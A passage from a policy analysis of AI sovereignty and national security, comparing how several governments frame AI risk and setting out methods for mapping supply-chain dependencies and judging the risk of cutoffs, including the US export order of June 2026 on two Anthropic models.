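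The British list of threats includes AI itself. In a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm even if it never "means" to. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in Parliament after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of AI ending the human species within ten years above 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham agreed that AI poses risks to national security but added that it could also help keep people safer. Burnham therefore spoke of AI as an ordinary risk, although Hubinger had described an existential threat, the first ingredient of securitisation.

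The British government has much stronger powers over investment in AI than over AI models. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions in listed sectors, including AI, and ministers can block a deal or attach conditions. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has no similar power to require developers to provide them. The questions to Burnham also followed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

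In March 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which aspects of national security. The government also had no clear definition of the "sovereign capabilities" that its strategy promises to develop. The committee asked the government to define these capabilities and say how much sovereignty each technology needs, because companies and research funders cannot plan without knowing.

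### Japan's two aims

Japanese policy distinguishes strategic autonomy from strategic indispensability, two ideas that Kendall's speech conflates. Autonomy means not depending too heavily on other countries for what keeps society and the economy running, while indispensability means having other countries depend on Japan. The governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed both aims together in December 2020, and the government's 2022 National Security Strategy adopted similar ones.

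Autonomy and indispensability reduce risk in different ways. If p is the chance that a supplier cuts Japan off in a given year and L is the harm this would do, the expected loss is p × L. Autonomy reduces L, because Japan has stocks, substitutes or its own producers. Indispensability reduces p, because a government that needs Japanese goods has a reason not to provoke Japan. Suppose p is 10% and L is 100 billion yen, so the expected loss is 10 billion yen. Halving either number cuts the loss to 5 billion, and halving both cuts it to 2.5 billion.

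Indispensability is the less dependable of the two. It doesn't protect a country from an earthquake at a foreign chip factory, and using it can weaken it. In July 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean firms needed to make chips and displays. Japan cited security concerns about how South Korea managed sensitive goods, while South Korea saw the controls as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. South Korea responded by funding domestic production and finding other suppliers, which reduced Japan's leverage.

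Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 gives the government powers to pursue the two aims. The Cabinet designates critical materials, and ministries can then support companies that secure their supply. Operators of essential infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, must submit plans for important equipment and outsourcing before they go ahead, and the responsible minister can order changes or a halt. The act also supports research on critical technologies and lets the government keep some patents secret. A separate AI law of 2025 created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister but set no penalties for companies that ignore it. Chatham House finds that Japan's reasons for building sovereign AI are mainly economic, including a sharply shrinking workforce.

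### The European Union, South Korea and India

The European Union cannot have an American-style security doctrine because its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, works through "economic security" instead. Its 2023 economic security strategy lists four kinds of risk: threats to supply chains, threats to critical infrastructure, leakage of technology, and other countries' use of economic dependence as a weapon. Later that year, the Commission named AI as one of four technologies that needed urgent risk assessment. Member states make the final decision on whether to block a foreign investment.

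Even so, the Commission has more formal power over frontier models than Trump's order gives the NSA. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes and treats the rest as a matter of product safety. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can do this without anyone declaring an emergency, which is close to the ordinary politics that Buzan and his colleagues preferred.

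European governments worry most about a US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data even when they store it abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about this among allies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, but under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act.

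South Korea's government has more ambitious rhetoric about sovereignty. Its lead AI strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part controlled by a foreign company or government, and freedom from what he calls the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the United States and China. The president chairs the national committee on AI strategy. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers safety and transparency but exempts AI used only for defence or national security. An older law gives the government stronger powers to protect "national core technologies", including advanced chipmaking. Companies need government approval to export such a technology if public money helped to develop it. The law helps keep Korean knowledge in the country, but it does not secure the foreign chips and software that Korean AI needs.

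India has relevant legal powers but has said little about how AI fits into its national security. It had published no overall national security strategy by the end of 2025, and Chatham House traces its interest in sovereign AI mainly to public services: healthcare, agriculture and the country's many languages. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing law, including the Information Technology Act, which lets officials block online services in the interests of India's sovereignty, defence or security. Officials used this power in June 2020 to ban 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, two weeks after a deadly clash on the border with China. They could presumably also use it to block a hosted AI model, but India has published little doctrine that would help a foreign supplier predict when.

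| Government | What it protects | Threats it counts | Who decides | Powers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Technological dominance, military and government systems | Models that can hack, foreign AI, suppliers who could disable a system | The president, and the NSA's director for covered models | Classified tests, contract termination, export controls |
| United Kingdom | Security and wellbeing of the British people | Hostile states, cyberattacks, excessive dependence, AI itself | Several departments, with unclear responsibilities | Blocking investments, but no power to demand a model |
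| European Union | Supply chains, infrastructure and technology | Economic coercion, leaks of technology, foreign legal claims on data | Member states for national security, the Commission for the market | National investment screening, and EU product law for models |
| Japan | Essential goods and services, and its technological position | Dependence, and disruption of infrastructure | The Cabinet and the responsible ministers | Screening of infrastructure equipment, support for supplies, secret patents |
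| South Korea | Control of the AI stack, and core industrial technology | Dependence on either great power, and leaks of technology | The president's committee for AI strategy, ministries for exports | Approval of technology exports |
| India | Sovereignty, defence and public services | Hostile foreign services, among others | Ministries, case by case | Blocking online services |

### Can a concept of security cover too much?

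Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, argued in *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991) that defining security broadly enough to include pollution, disease and recessions would destroy the field's coherence and make each problem harder to solve. Similarly, if a government treats food prices, border control and AI chips all as matters of national security, its finance ministry cannot use that label to decide which to fund first.

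A broad definition of AI security also invites protectionism. Trade agreements usually make exceptions for security, and outsiders can rarely check a security claim because the evidence is often secret. A company that wants protection from foreign competition therefore has good reason to describe its rivals as a security threat.

The British case strongly supports the first complaint. The strategy commits the country to spending 5% of national income on security by 2035, including 1.5% on security and resilience more broadly, and the parliamentary committee asked for greater clarity about that smaller target. Kendall also made a commercial argument in her speech at a defence institute, saying that 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. That is a reason to build the industry whether or not it makes anyone safer. The evidence of outright protectionism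 is weaker, since she also said that Britain would continue to use the best technology and welcome foreign investment. Japan's 2019 chemical controls better illustrate the suspicion that security labels attract, though the two governments never agreed on the motive.

The case for a broad concept of AI security is that separate ministries miss risks that span their responsibilities. On 5 June 2026, for example, the US president issued a memorandum ordering that no company or adversary should be able to switch off AI that national security staff depend on. A week later, parts of the NSA lost access to an Anthropic model because of Commerce Department action against the company, Defense One reports. The memorandum had guarded against companies and foreign enemies, but the interruption came from another part of the same government. The Pentagon also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while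 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using a version of the company's Mythos model experimentally.

These failures happened under a president who had already declared AI a national security priority, so the declaration alone was not enough to coordinate the government. Similarly, Britain's strategy covers almost everything, but the committee still could not tell which department was responsible for what. A government needs someone with the authority to compare different ministries' decisions, and that depends more on how the government is organised than on how it defines AI security.

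The reply supports a wide search for risks, but the objection is strongest against wide powers. Japan's 2022 act comes closest to separating the search from the powers, because its underlying concept is broad but its powers apply to published lists of materials and infrastructure sectors. Companies can read the lists and dispute what is on them. Nobody outside the American government can do that with the NSA's threshold, even though it measures a much narrower threat.

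Published lists go out of date because technology changes faster than officials revise them. Japan's Cabinet designated its first critical materials in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The list included semiconductors and cloud software but not AI models.

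## Mapping what a country depends on

A government cannot keep a list of critical technologies up to date unless it knows what its own services run on, and even the largest buyers often don't know. The US Defense Department estimates that over 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the main federal procurement database contains little information on where suppliers make those goods. AI makes this harder because a ministry usually deals only with the last company in a long chain.

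### From a service back to its suppliers

A workable procedure starts with public services and traces each one back:

1. List the uses of AI that would do serious harm if they stopped, and decide how long each could be out of action.
2. Trace each use through the stack, from the application to the model, cloud, data centre and chips, and on to the factories and materials behind them.
3. At each layer, record the supplier, its parent company and every state whose laws could stop the supply.
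4. Estimate how long the service would keep running without that supplier, and how long a replacement would take.

The first step is to define what counts as part of the AI supply chain. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that a very broad definition makes it hard to set priorities, while a very narrow one leaves out some risks.

European banks already do much of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, using a template published on EUR-Lex. A bank ranks the company it pays as 1, that company's subcontractor as 2, and so on. For critical functions, it records the supplier's home country and ultimate parent, the law that governs the contract, and where the supplier stores and processes data. It also sets a recovery target in hours and grades how hard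 the supplier would be to replace. If replacement would be very hard, the bank must say whether that is because there is no real alternative or because moving would be too difficult. Governments should make the same distinction, because money and preparation can make a move easier but cannot quickly produce a second maker of EUV machines.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how regulators then combined the registers to find the suppliers on which the whole sector depends. They named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). No bank could have identified these shared dependencies from its own register. A bank might be able to move to another cloud in six months on its own, but not if every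 other bank has to move at the same time. National estimates of replacement time have to allow for the resulting delay.

The template tracks companies that provide technology services, so a bank can complete it without learning who made the chips. Public documents fill part of the gap. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents, and built a network of about 9,700 organisations. They ranked the most connected organisations by who supplies whom. TSMC was furthest upstream, while US federal agencies, the US military and Uber were near the downstream end.

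The search began with 36 model developers, so it covers those companies best, and it misses private deals. About four-fifths of the relationships appear in only one document. Even heavy press coverage can mislead. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from $20 billion to $100 billion. A government can get better information by requiring its own contractors to disclose their subcontractors.

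### How long each layer lasts without its supplier

The last step of the procedure needs two numbers for each layer. If T is the time the service keeps running after the supply ends, and R is the time it takes to bring a replacement into use, the gap in service is

G = R − T, or zero if T is longer than R.

Suppose an ambulance service turns emergency calls into text with a model in a national data centre. It then sends the text to a hosted American model, which suggests how urgent each call is. With made-up but plausible times, part of its map might look like this:

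| Layer | Who could end the supply | What happens next | T | R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or the US government | Requests fail at once | 0 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Licensed cloud software, run by a local firm | The American software company or the US government | The software runs without updates or security fixes | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Accelerators in the data centre | The US government, or anything that halts production in Taiwan | Installed chips work, but the operator cannot replace them or add more | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years |

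The hosted model has the shortest gap, but it is the one that begins today. It is also the cheapest to close, either with an open-weight fallback or with dispatchers who have practised sorting calls themselves. The chip gap is the longest and would not open for four years, but a government that waits until then to start work will face the full ten years.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that most states outside the United States and China reach frontier AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. For this kind of access, T is zero, as customers of two Anthropic models found in June 2026. Chip restrictions first disrupt the computing capacity a country is still building. US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

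T can also be shorter than the life of the equipment. If the ambulance service's data centre is half full and its workload doubles every year, it will run out of capacity in twelve months even if no chip fails. R depends on how good the replacement has to be, so officials should write down the lowest quality they would accept. They should also test their estimate of R by switching the supplier off for a day, because without a trial the estimate is mostly a guess.

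### Measuring concentration

Replacement usually takes longest where there are few suppliers. The standard measure of this is the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the suppliers in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one company has 90% of a market and another has 10%, H = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Two equal suppliers would give 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal suppliers that would give the same H. Here it is about 1.2, so the second company adds only about 0.2 to the equivalent number of suppliers.

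*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper from the State University of New York, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. Competition authorities usually multiply H by 10,000, and American ones call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Market | Largest share | H | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 0.11 | 8.7 |
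| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies together) | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The figure for packaging is 0.81 rather than 0.82 because Akimitsu does not square the shares of small suppliers grouped together in the data, so the true figure can only be higher. The figure for models comes from a single service that passes requests on to many developers, so it is a rough guide to the market.

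The models row also hides how few countries the models come from. In 2025, by Akimitsu's count of frontier model releases, the index by developer was about 0.05, equivalent to about 20 companies with equal shares. But Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, so the index by country was at least 0.40, equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares. A ministry that divides its work equally between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI has an index of 0.33 by company and 1 by country. It is well protected against the failure of one company but has little protection against US export restrictions.

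A high index does not prove that a supplier is hard to replace. Magerman and Consonni (2026), in *Quantifying strategic dependance*, object that such measures leave out how easily buyers can switch, which largely determines the harm from a cutoff. An analysis for the EIB, the EU's investment bank, began with 5,381 products that the Union imported before the 2008 financial crisis and found 272 vulnerabilities, using concentration and two other tests. Only 29 remained after the analysts also tested for reliance on imports from outside the EU and for the scope to change supplier.

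Akimitsu answers that each market in the AI study is a single production step with little or no substitute. This is convincing for EUV machines but less so for models, because customers can often switch to a rival within weeks. The index is therefore best used to decide which suppliers to investigate first. How much each supplier matters then depends on how long it would take to replace.

### Why an average across layers misleads

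A service needs all seven layers of the stack to run, so strength in one layer can't make up for the lack of another. Averaging the layers hides this, although it is the easiest way to produce the single score that ministers like. Singh and Sengupta define their sovereignty index as a weighted sum of four pillars, which lets a country offset a low mark on one with a high mark on another. If a country scores 1 for each layer it has secured and 0 for each it has not, one that has secured everything except cloud averages 0.86, even though the service can't run without cloud.

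An alternative supplier can replace another in the same layer but can't make up for a failure in a different layer. If a service has two clouds and either can carry the full load, it needs only one of them to keep running, but it still needs a model, power and chips. Each layer's score should therefore be that of its best available supplier, and the service's score should be that of its worst layer.

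The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* uses a version of this rule. Officials buying cloud services for EU institutions gave each bidder a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. A bidder's overall level was the lowest of the eight. The Commission also calculated a weighted score, but used it only to compare bidders that had reached the required minimum of level 2.

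The drawback of the rule is that a weakness shared by all providers can lower all their ratings. Level 4 requires a service with no critical dependence outside the EU, and the Commission concedes that existing reliance on foreign chips and hardware makes this unattainable for now. It suggests relaxing the top level so that buyers can still tell providers apart. Another option is to report T and R for the weakest layer, which would distinguish a provider that could run for years on its existing chips from one that would stop in an hour.

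### What governments are building

Which weak layers a government should fix first depends on why it wants its own AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a two-part framework. An analyst first identifies a state's motives, which CSET groups into national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over sensitive data and infrastructure) and soft power (values and culture). The analyst then notes which technical layers the state builds and which it buys.

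CSET applies this to five countries. It identifies the main motive as national interest for the United States and China, technological sovereignty for France, soft power for Singapore, and all three for India. Singapore has created language models that represent Southeast Asia better, while using American and Chinese technology elsewhere. Foreign chips are a small problem for that purpose but would be a larger one for an air defence system. CSET calls such mixtures "partial sovereignty" and argues that countries build AI this way in practice.

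The framework is more useful for describing a strategy than for choosing one. "National interest" includes both jobs and defence, which can be reasons to prioritise different layers, and India's ministers could not use the country's three motives to decide where to start. CSET also relies on national documents and leaders' statements, so it captures the motives that governments are willing to announce.

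CNAS, a Washington think tank, has made the broadest count of government-backed AI projects, finding 184 in 67 countries by June 2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has material government support, an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset, and a substantial investment. Where budgets are public, the minimum is $2 million of government money for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. Computing equipment must be in the country or its region. The index excludes the United States, China, and contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to commercial AI.

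This last exclusion makes sense for a list of national projects, but it leaves out the kind of dependence where access can be cut off fastest. A country that runs half its ministries on a hosted American model and has one small public data centre would appear in the index only because of the data centre. The index also includes projects that governments have announced but not built, and it counts a $2 million cluster and a billion-dollar one as one project each.

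Even sovereign AI projects rely heavily on foreign companies. Over three-fifths of the projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The real shares are probably higher, since some entries, such as a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, do not specify their chips.

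CNAS concludes that a country which builds a national data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure" to another layer of American technology. This is true, but the shift can still be very valuable. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips that SK Telecom had bought. If Nvidia stopped selling, the group would still have the model and the chips. Abu Dhabi's government cloud also runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the country, but Oracle, an American company, provides the cloud service. The emirate keeps its data at home, but if Oracle withdrew, the service could stop much sooner than the Korean model would, unless the contract lets local staff take over.

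### The leaders' own dependencies

Even the United States and China have serious gaps in what they can produce themselves. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins these processors to their memory. A survey that recorded only the seller's headquarters would count Nvidia's chips as American and miss the dependence on Taiwan.

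American industry also relies on Chinese minerals. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and processes 90% of its rare earths. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025. Mapping dependence by where a mineral is mined can easily point to the wrong country. Most cobalt, for example, comes from mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of it.

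Spending is a poor guide to dependencies like these, because an input can be essential to a product while making up very little of its cost. If gallium accounts for 0.01% of the cost of a component, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.001% to that cost, but the factory would be unable to make the component without any gallium.

China's worst gap is in chipmaking equipment. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, which China cannot buy, and five companies hold 70% of the world market for all chipmaking equipment. Foreign machines already in Chinese factories keep working, but they need spare parts and servicing, and Chinese firms have been trying to replace them. The record of who can block the supply should list more than one government, because ASML is Dutch but makes the light source for its EUV machines in California, which gives the US government a say.

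China's gap in chipmaking equipment will probably take longer to close than America's gap in gallium. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have, and Akimitsu concludes that China's dominance comes from its processing industry rather than its geology. Other countries can build refineries in a few years if they accept higher costs. EUV technology and TSMC's manufacturing experience take far longer to build up, so America's reliance on Taiwanese factories, like China's equipment gap, would take longer to end.

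### Mistaking location for control

Where data is stored, who can access it and who can stop the service are separate matters, so a government does not necessarily control a service whose data stays in the country. Assuming that it does is the easiest error to make on these maps. Meinhardt and colleagues describe three kinds of "sovereign" cloud that treat location, access and the power to stop a service differently.

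In the first, an American company runs the cloud and adds technical controls. For example, Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so the company cannot read their data. But these customers can still lose access to the computers that process their data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues interpret this as an admission that American law still applies to them.

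In the second, a local company runs the cloud with foreign technology. The French defence group Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology and aims to keep data under European law. This offers better legal protection, but the operator still needs Google's updates. At level 2 of the European Commission's scale, a service can keep running after a break with its technology supplier, but it loses its security patches and becomes easier to attack over time.

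The third kind is disconnected from the supplier's network, and sometimes from the internet. It suits defence and intelligence work and offers the best protection against a sudden cutoff, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

Officials can also stop tracing dependencies too early. They might count two national cloud companies as a main supplier and a backup when both rent their accelerators from the same American firm. The Commission therefore tells buyers to check every subcontractor and supplier behind a bid, at every technical layer. In its first tender, bidders had to answer 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each layer. The Commission found that checking the bidders' own declarations took its staff a great deal of work.

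## Judging whether a supplier might cut off access

A map of suppliers helps a government estimate how much harm a cutoff would do. The likelihood of a cutoff depends on officials in another country, who may not know what they would do in a crisis. An assessor can still study how their leverage works, what they have done before and what they would lose by cutting off access.

### How dependence becomes leverage

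The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state gains power over other countries' networks. Payment systems and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways.

The chokepoint effect is the power to deny access to a network. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions. The panopticon effect is the power to watch a network's traffic. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance.

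A hosted model makes it possible both to watch customers and to cut them off. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent to break into about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the requests ran on its service. Few governments would object to this monitoring, but if a foreign ministry drafts its negotiating position on a hosted model, the supplier may be able to see those requests too. The two powers also conflict, because a state that cuts off a customer can no longer watch what the customer does.

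Economists have modelled how much a state can extract by threatening a cutoff. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger do so in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023). In its simplest form, the logic is that a customer compares the cost of giving in with the cost of losing the supply. If V is the yearly value of the foreign supply and A is the value of the best alternative, the threat can extract concessions worth at most

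V − A.

Suppose a hosted model is worth $100 million a year to a country and its best fallback is worth $70 million. The country will accept a demand from the supplier that costs it up to $30 million a year and refuse anything more expensive. If the country raises the fallback's value to $90 million, that limit drops to $10 million, even if it never uses the fallback.

A powerful state can also combine threats. If a country would lose $30 million without American models and another $50 million without American chips, Washington could threaten to cut off both and extract up to $80 million with a single demand. A good fallback model therefore gives limited protection to a country that still needs chips from the same state.

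Leverage also rises faster than market share. In a standard trade model, losing suppliers that account for a share s of spending multiplies the cost of the service by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)),

where σ is higher when buyers can switch more easily. If σ is 3, losing suppliers with 90% of the market multiplies the cost by 3.2, and losing suppliers with 80% multiplies it by 2.2. Reducing the share from 50% to 40% makes much less difference, lowering the multiple from 1.4 to 1.3. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the same three economists conclude that a little diversification away from a near-monopoly can greatly reduce its power. They also warn that countries which all diversify separately lose economies of scale and can end up worse off together.

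Here too, companies that one government can command count as one supplier. The models also assume that this government wants something from the customer, but it may cut off access because it fears the technology or is in a dispute with the developer, and then the customer has nothing to concede. The American order of June 2026, for example, came with no demand that a foreign customer could have met.

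### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released two versions of a new model days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's client alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was for general users and had safeguards against certain hacking tasks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and was available to fewer customers.

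According to Rasser, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about a day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

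The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans, and did so that evening. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, so it came within about seven hours of the letter. Anthropic's older models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable one the order didn't cover. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

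The reasons for the order are still in dispute. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials had told the company about the jailbreak. It replied that the technique unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one instance, and could probably unlock similar abilities in other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right, the order removed little of the danger. Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether any third party had validated the researchers' findings.

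Others suspected a grudge. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's publicity, which had presented Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly.

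A foreign buyer needs to know which explanation is right because the two require different precautions. If the government was punishing Anthropic, a contract with a second American developer would have helped. If it was reacting to the model's hacking ability, it could do the same to any developer whose model became good enough at hacking, and the buyer would need a fallback outside American control.

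Allied leaders met at the G7 summit in Evian, France, the following week. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy from American AI companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the curbs deprived cyber defenders of their strongest tools.

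Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute, concluded that Europe needs more data centres, chip factories and energy. According to DW, he said that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. More data centres would help Europe run open-weight models, but they would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic held the weights.

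The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown saying the change authorised release to specific trusted partners. On the same day, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was for the United States only. Foreign customers had to wait while selected American users began using the model, but they did not lose a service they already had.

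The Commerce Department then revoked the order altogether, as Shenzhen's trade promotion centre noted in its 6 July bulletin. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, while Conner writes in Lawfare that both models were back on 1 July.

### How much one order can tell a buyer

Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order shows that Washington can, in practice, stop foreign access to a hosted model within hours and without new legislation, and that allies are not guaranteed an exemption.

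Whether the order was legal is still unsettled. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review pointed out that when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server, the software stays in the country. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that Congress had not granted the power to issue the order. A ruling against the government would help future customers, but lawsuits usually take months or years, and Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening.

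The order is much weaker evidence of what Washington intends to do next. A government might have issued it to pressure allies, or only because it feared hackers or disliked Anthropic, and the order gives little reason to favour one explanation over the others. The refusal to exempt Britain is slightly better evidence, because it shows that officials gave little weight to the harm to a close ally even after Britain complained.

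One event is also a poor basis for estimating how often such orders will come. An assessor might count one government order of this kind in four years of hosted chatbots, starting with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If orders arrive at random and at a constant rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one order every 160 years to about one every nine months. The rate probably isn't constant, though, because models are getting better at the hacking that worried officials.

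The next cutoff could also last longer. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so an order aimed at foreigners also hurt American companies, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute their access. Once developers and their business customers can do this reliably, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, with much less harm to the American economy.

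### American controls since 2022

Assessors have a longer record to study for export controls on chips. In August 2022 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. General rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them followed on 7 October. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just outside them. It also extended the licensing rules to more than 40 other countries.

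The Biden administration's last major step was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, in January 2025. Under the rule, eighteen allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions, about 120 countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

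The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Officials then both tightened and relaxed the controls on China.

| Date | American action | Who lost or regained access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | China | Later rules built on it |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | China and over 40 other countries | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for China |
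| January 2025 | Diffusion rule on chips and closed weights | Most of the world, with 18 countries largely exempt | The Commerce Department dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | China | The administration reversed course in July |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 | China regained some access | The government asked for a quarter of the revenue |
| June 2026 | Licences for two hosted models | Every foreign country | The Commerce Department revoked the order within three weeks |

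China has faced American restrictions under two presidents of different parties, so a Chinese planner has good reason to expect more. American policy towards friendly countries has been much less stable. The diffusion rule of January 2025 put Britain and Japan in the most trusted group, but seventeen months later both countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

The diffusion rule restricted transfers of a model's weights but left foreigners free to use the model over the internet, so they could not have foreseen from it the June 2026 order, which restricted that use. An assessor who looks only at published rules will therefore miss part of the danger. In August 2022, April 2025 and June 2026, the government began by writing to one company, and outsiders could not comment on the restriction before it took effect.

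The chip record also shows that American controls can serve as bargaining tools as well as safety measures. The reversals of 2025 came during trade talks with China, and in December the government wanted a share of the revenue. This makes coercion of a smaller customer more plausible than the June order alone would suggest, though most of the chip measures were aimed at a rival.

### Could China stop releasing its best models?

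Many governments plan to fall back on open-weight models if they lose American services, and the best of these models are Chinese. If Beijing banned further releases, a government would still have the copy it already holds but would get no later versions. A copy six months behind the frontier when releases stopped would be eighteen months behind a year later, unless the government found another source.

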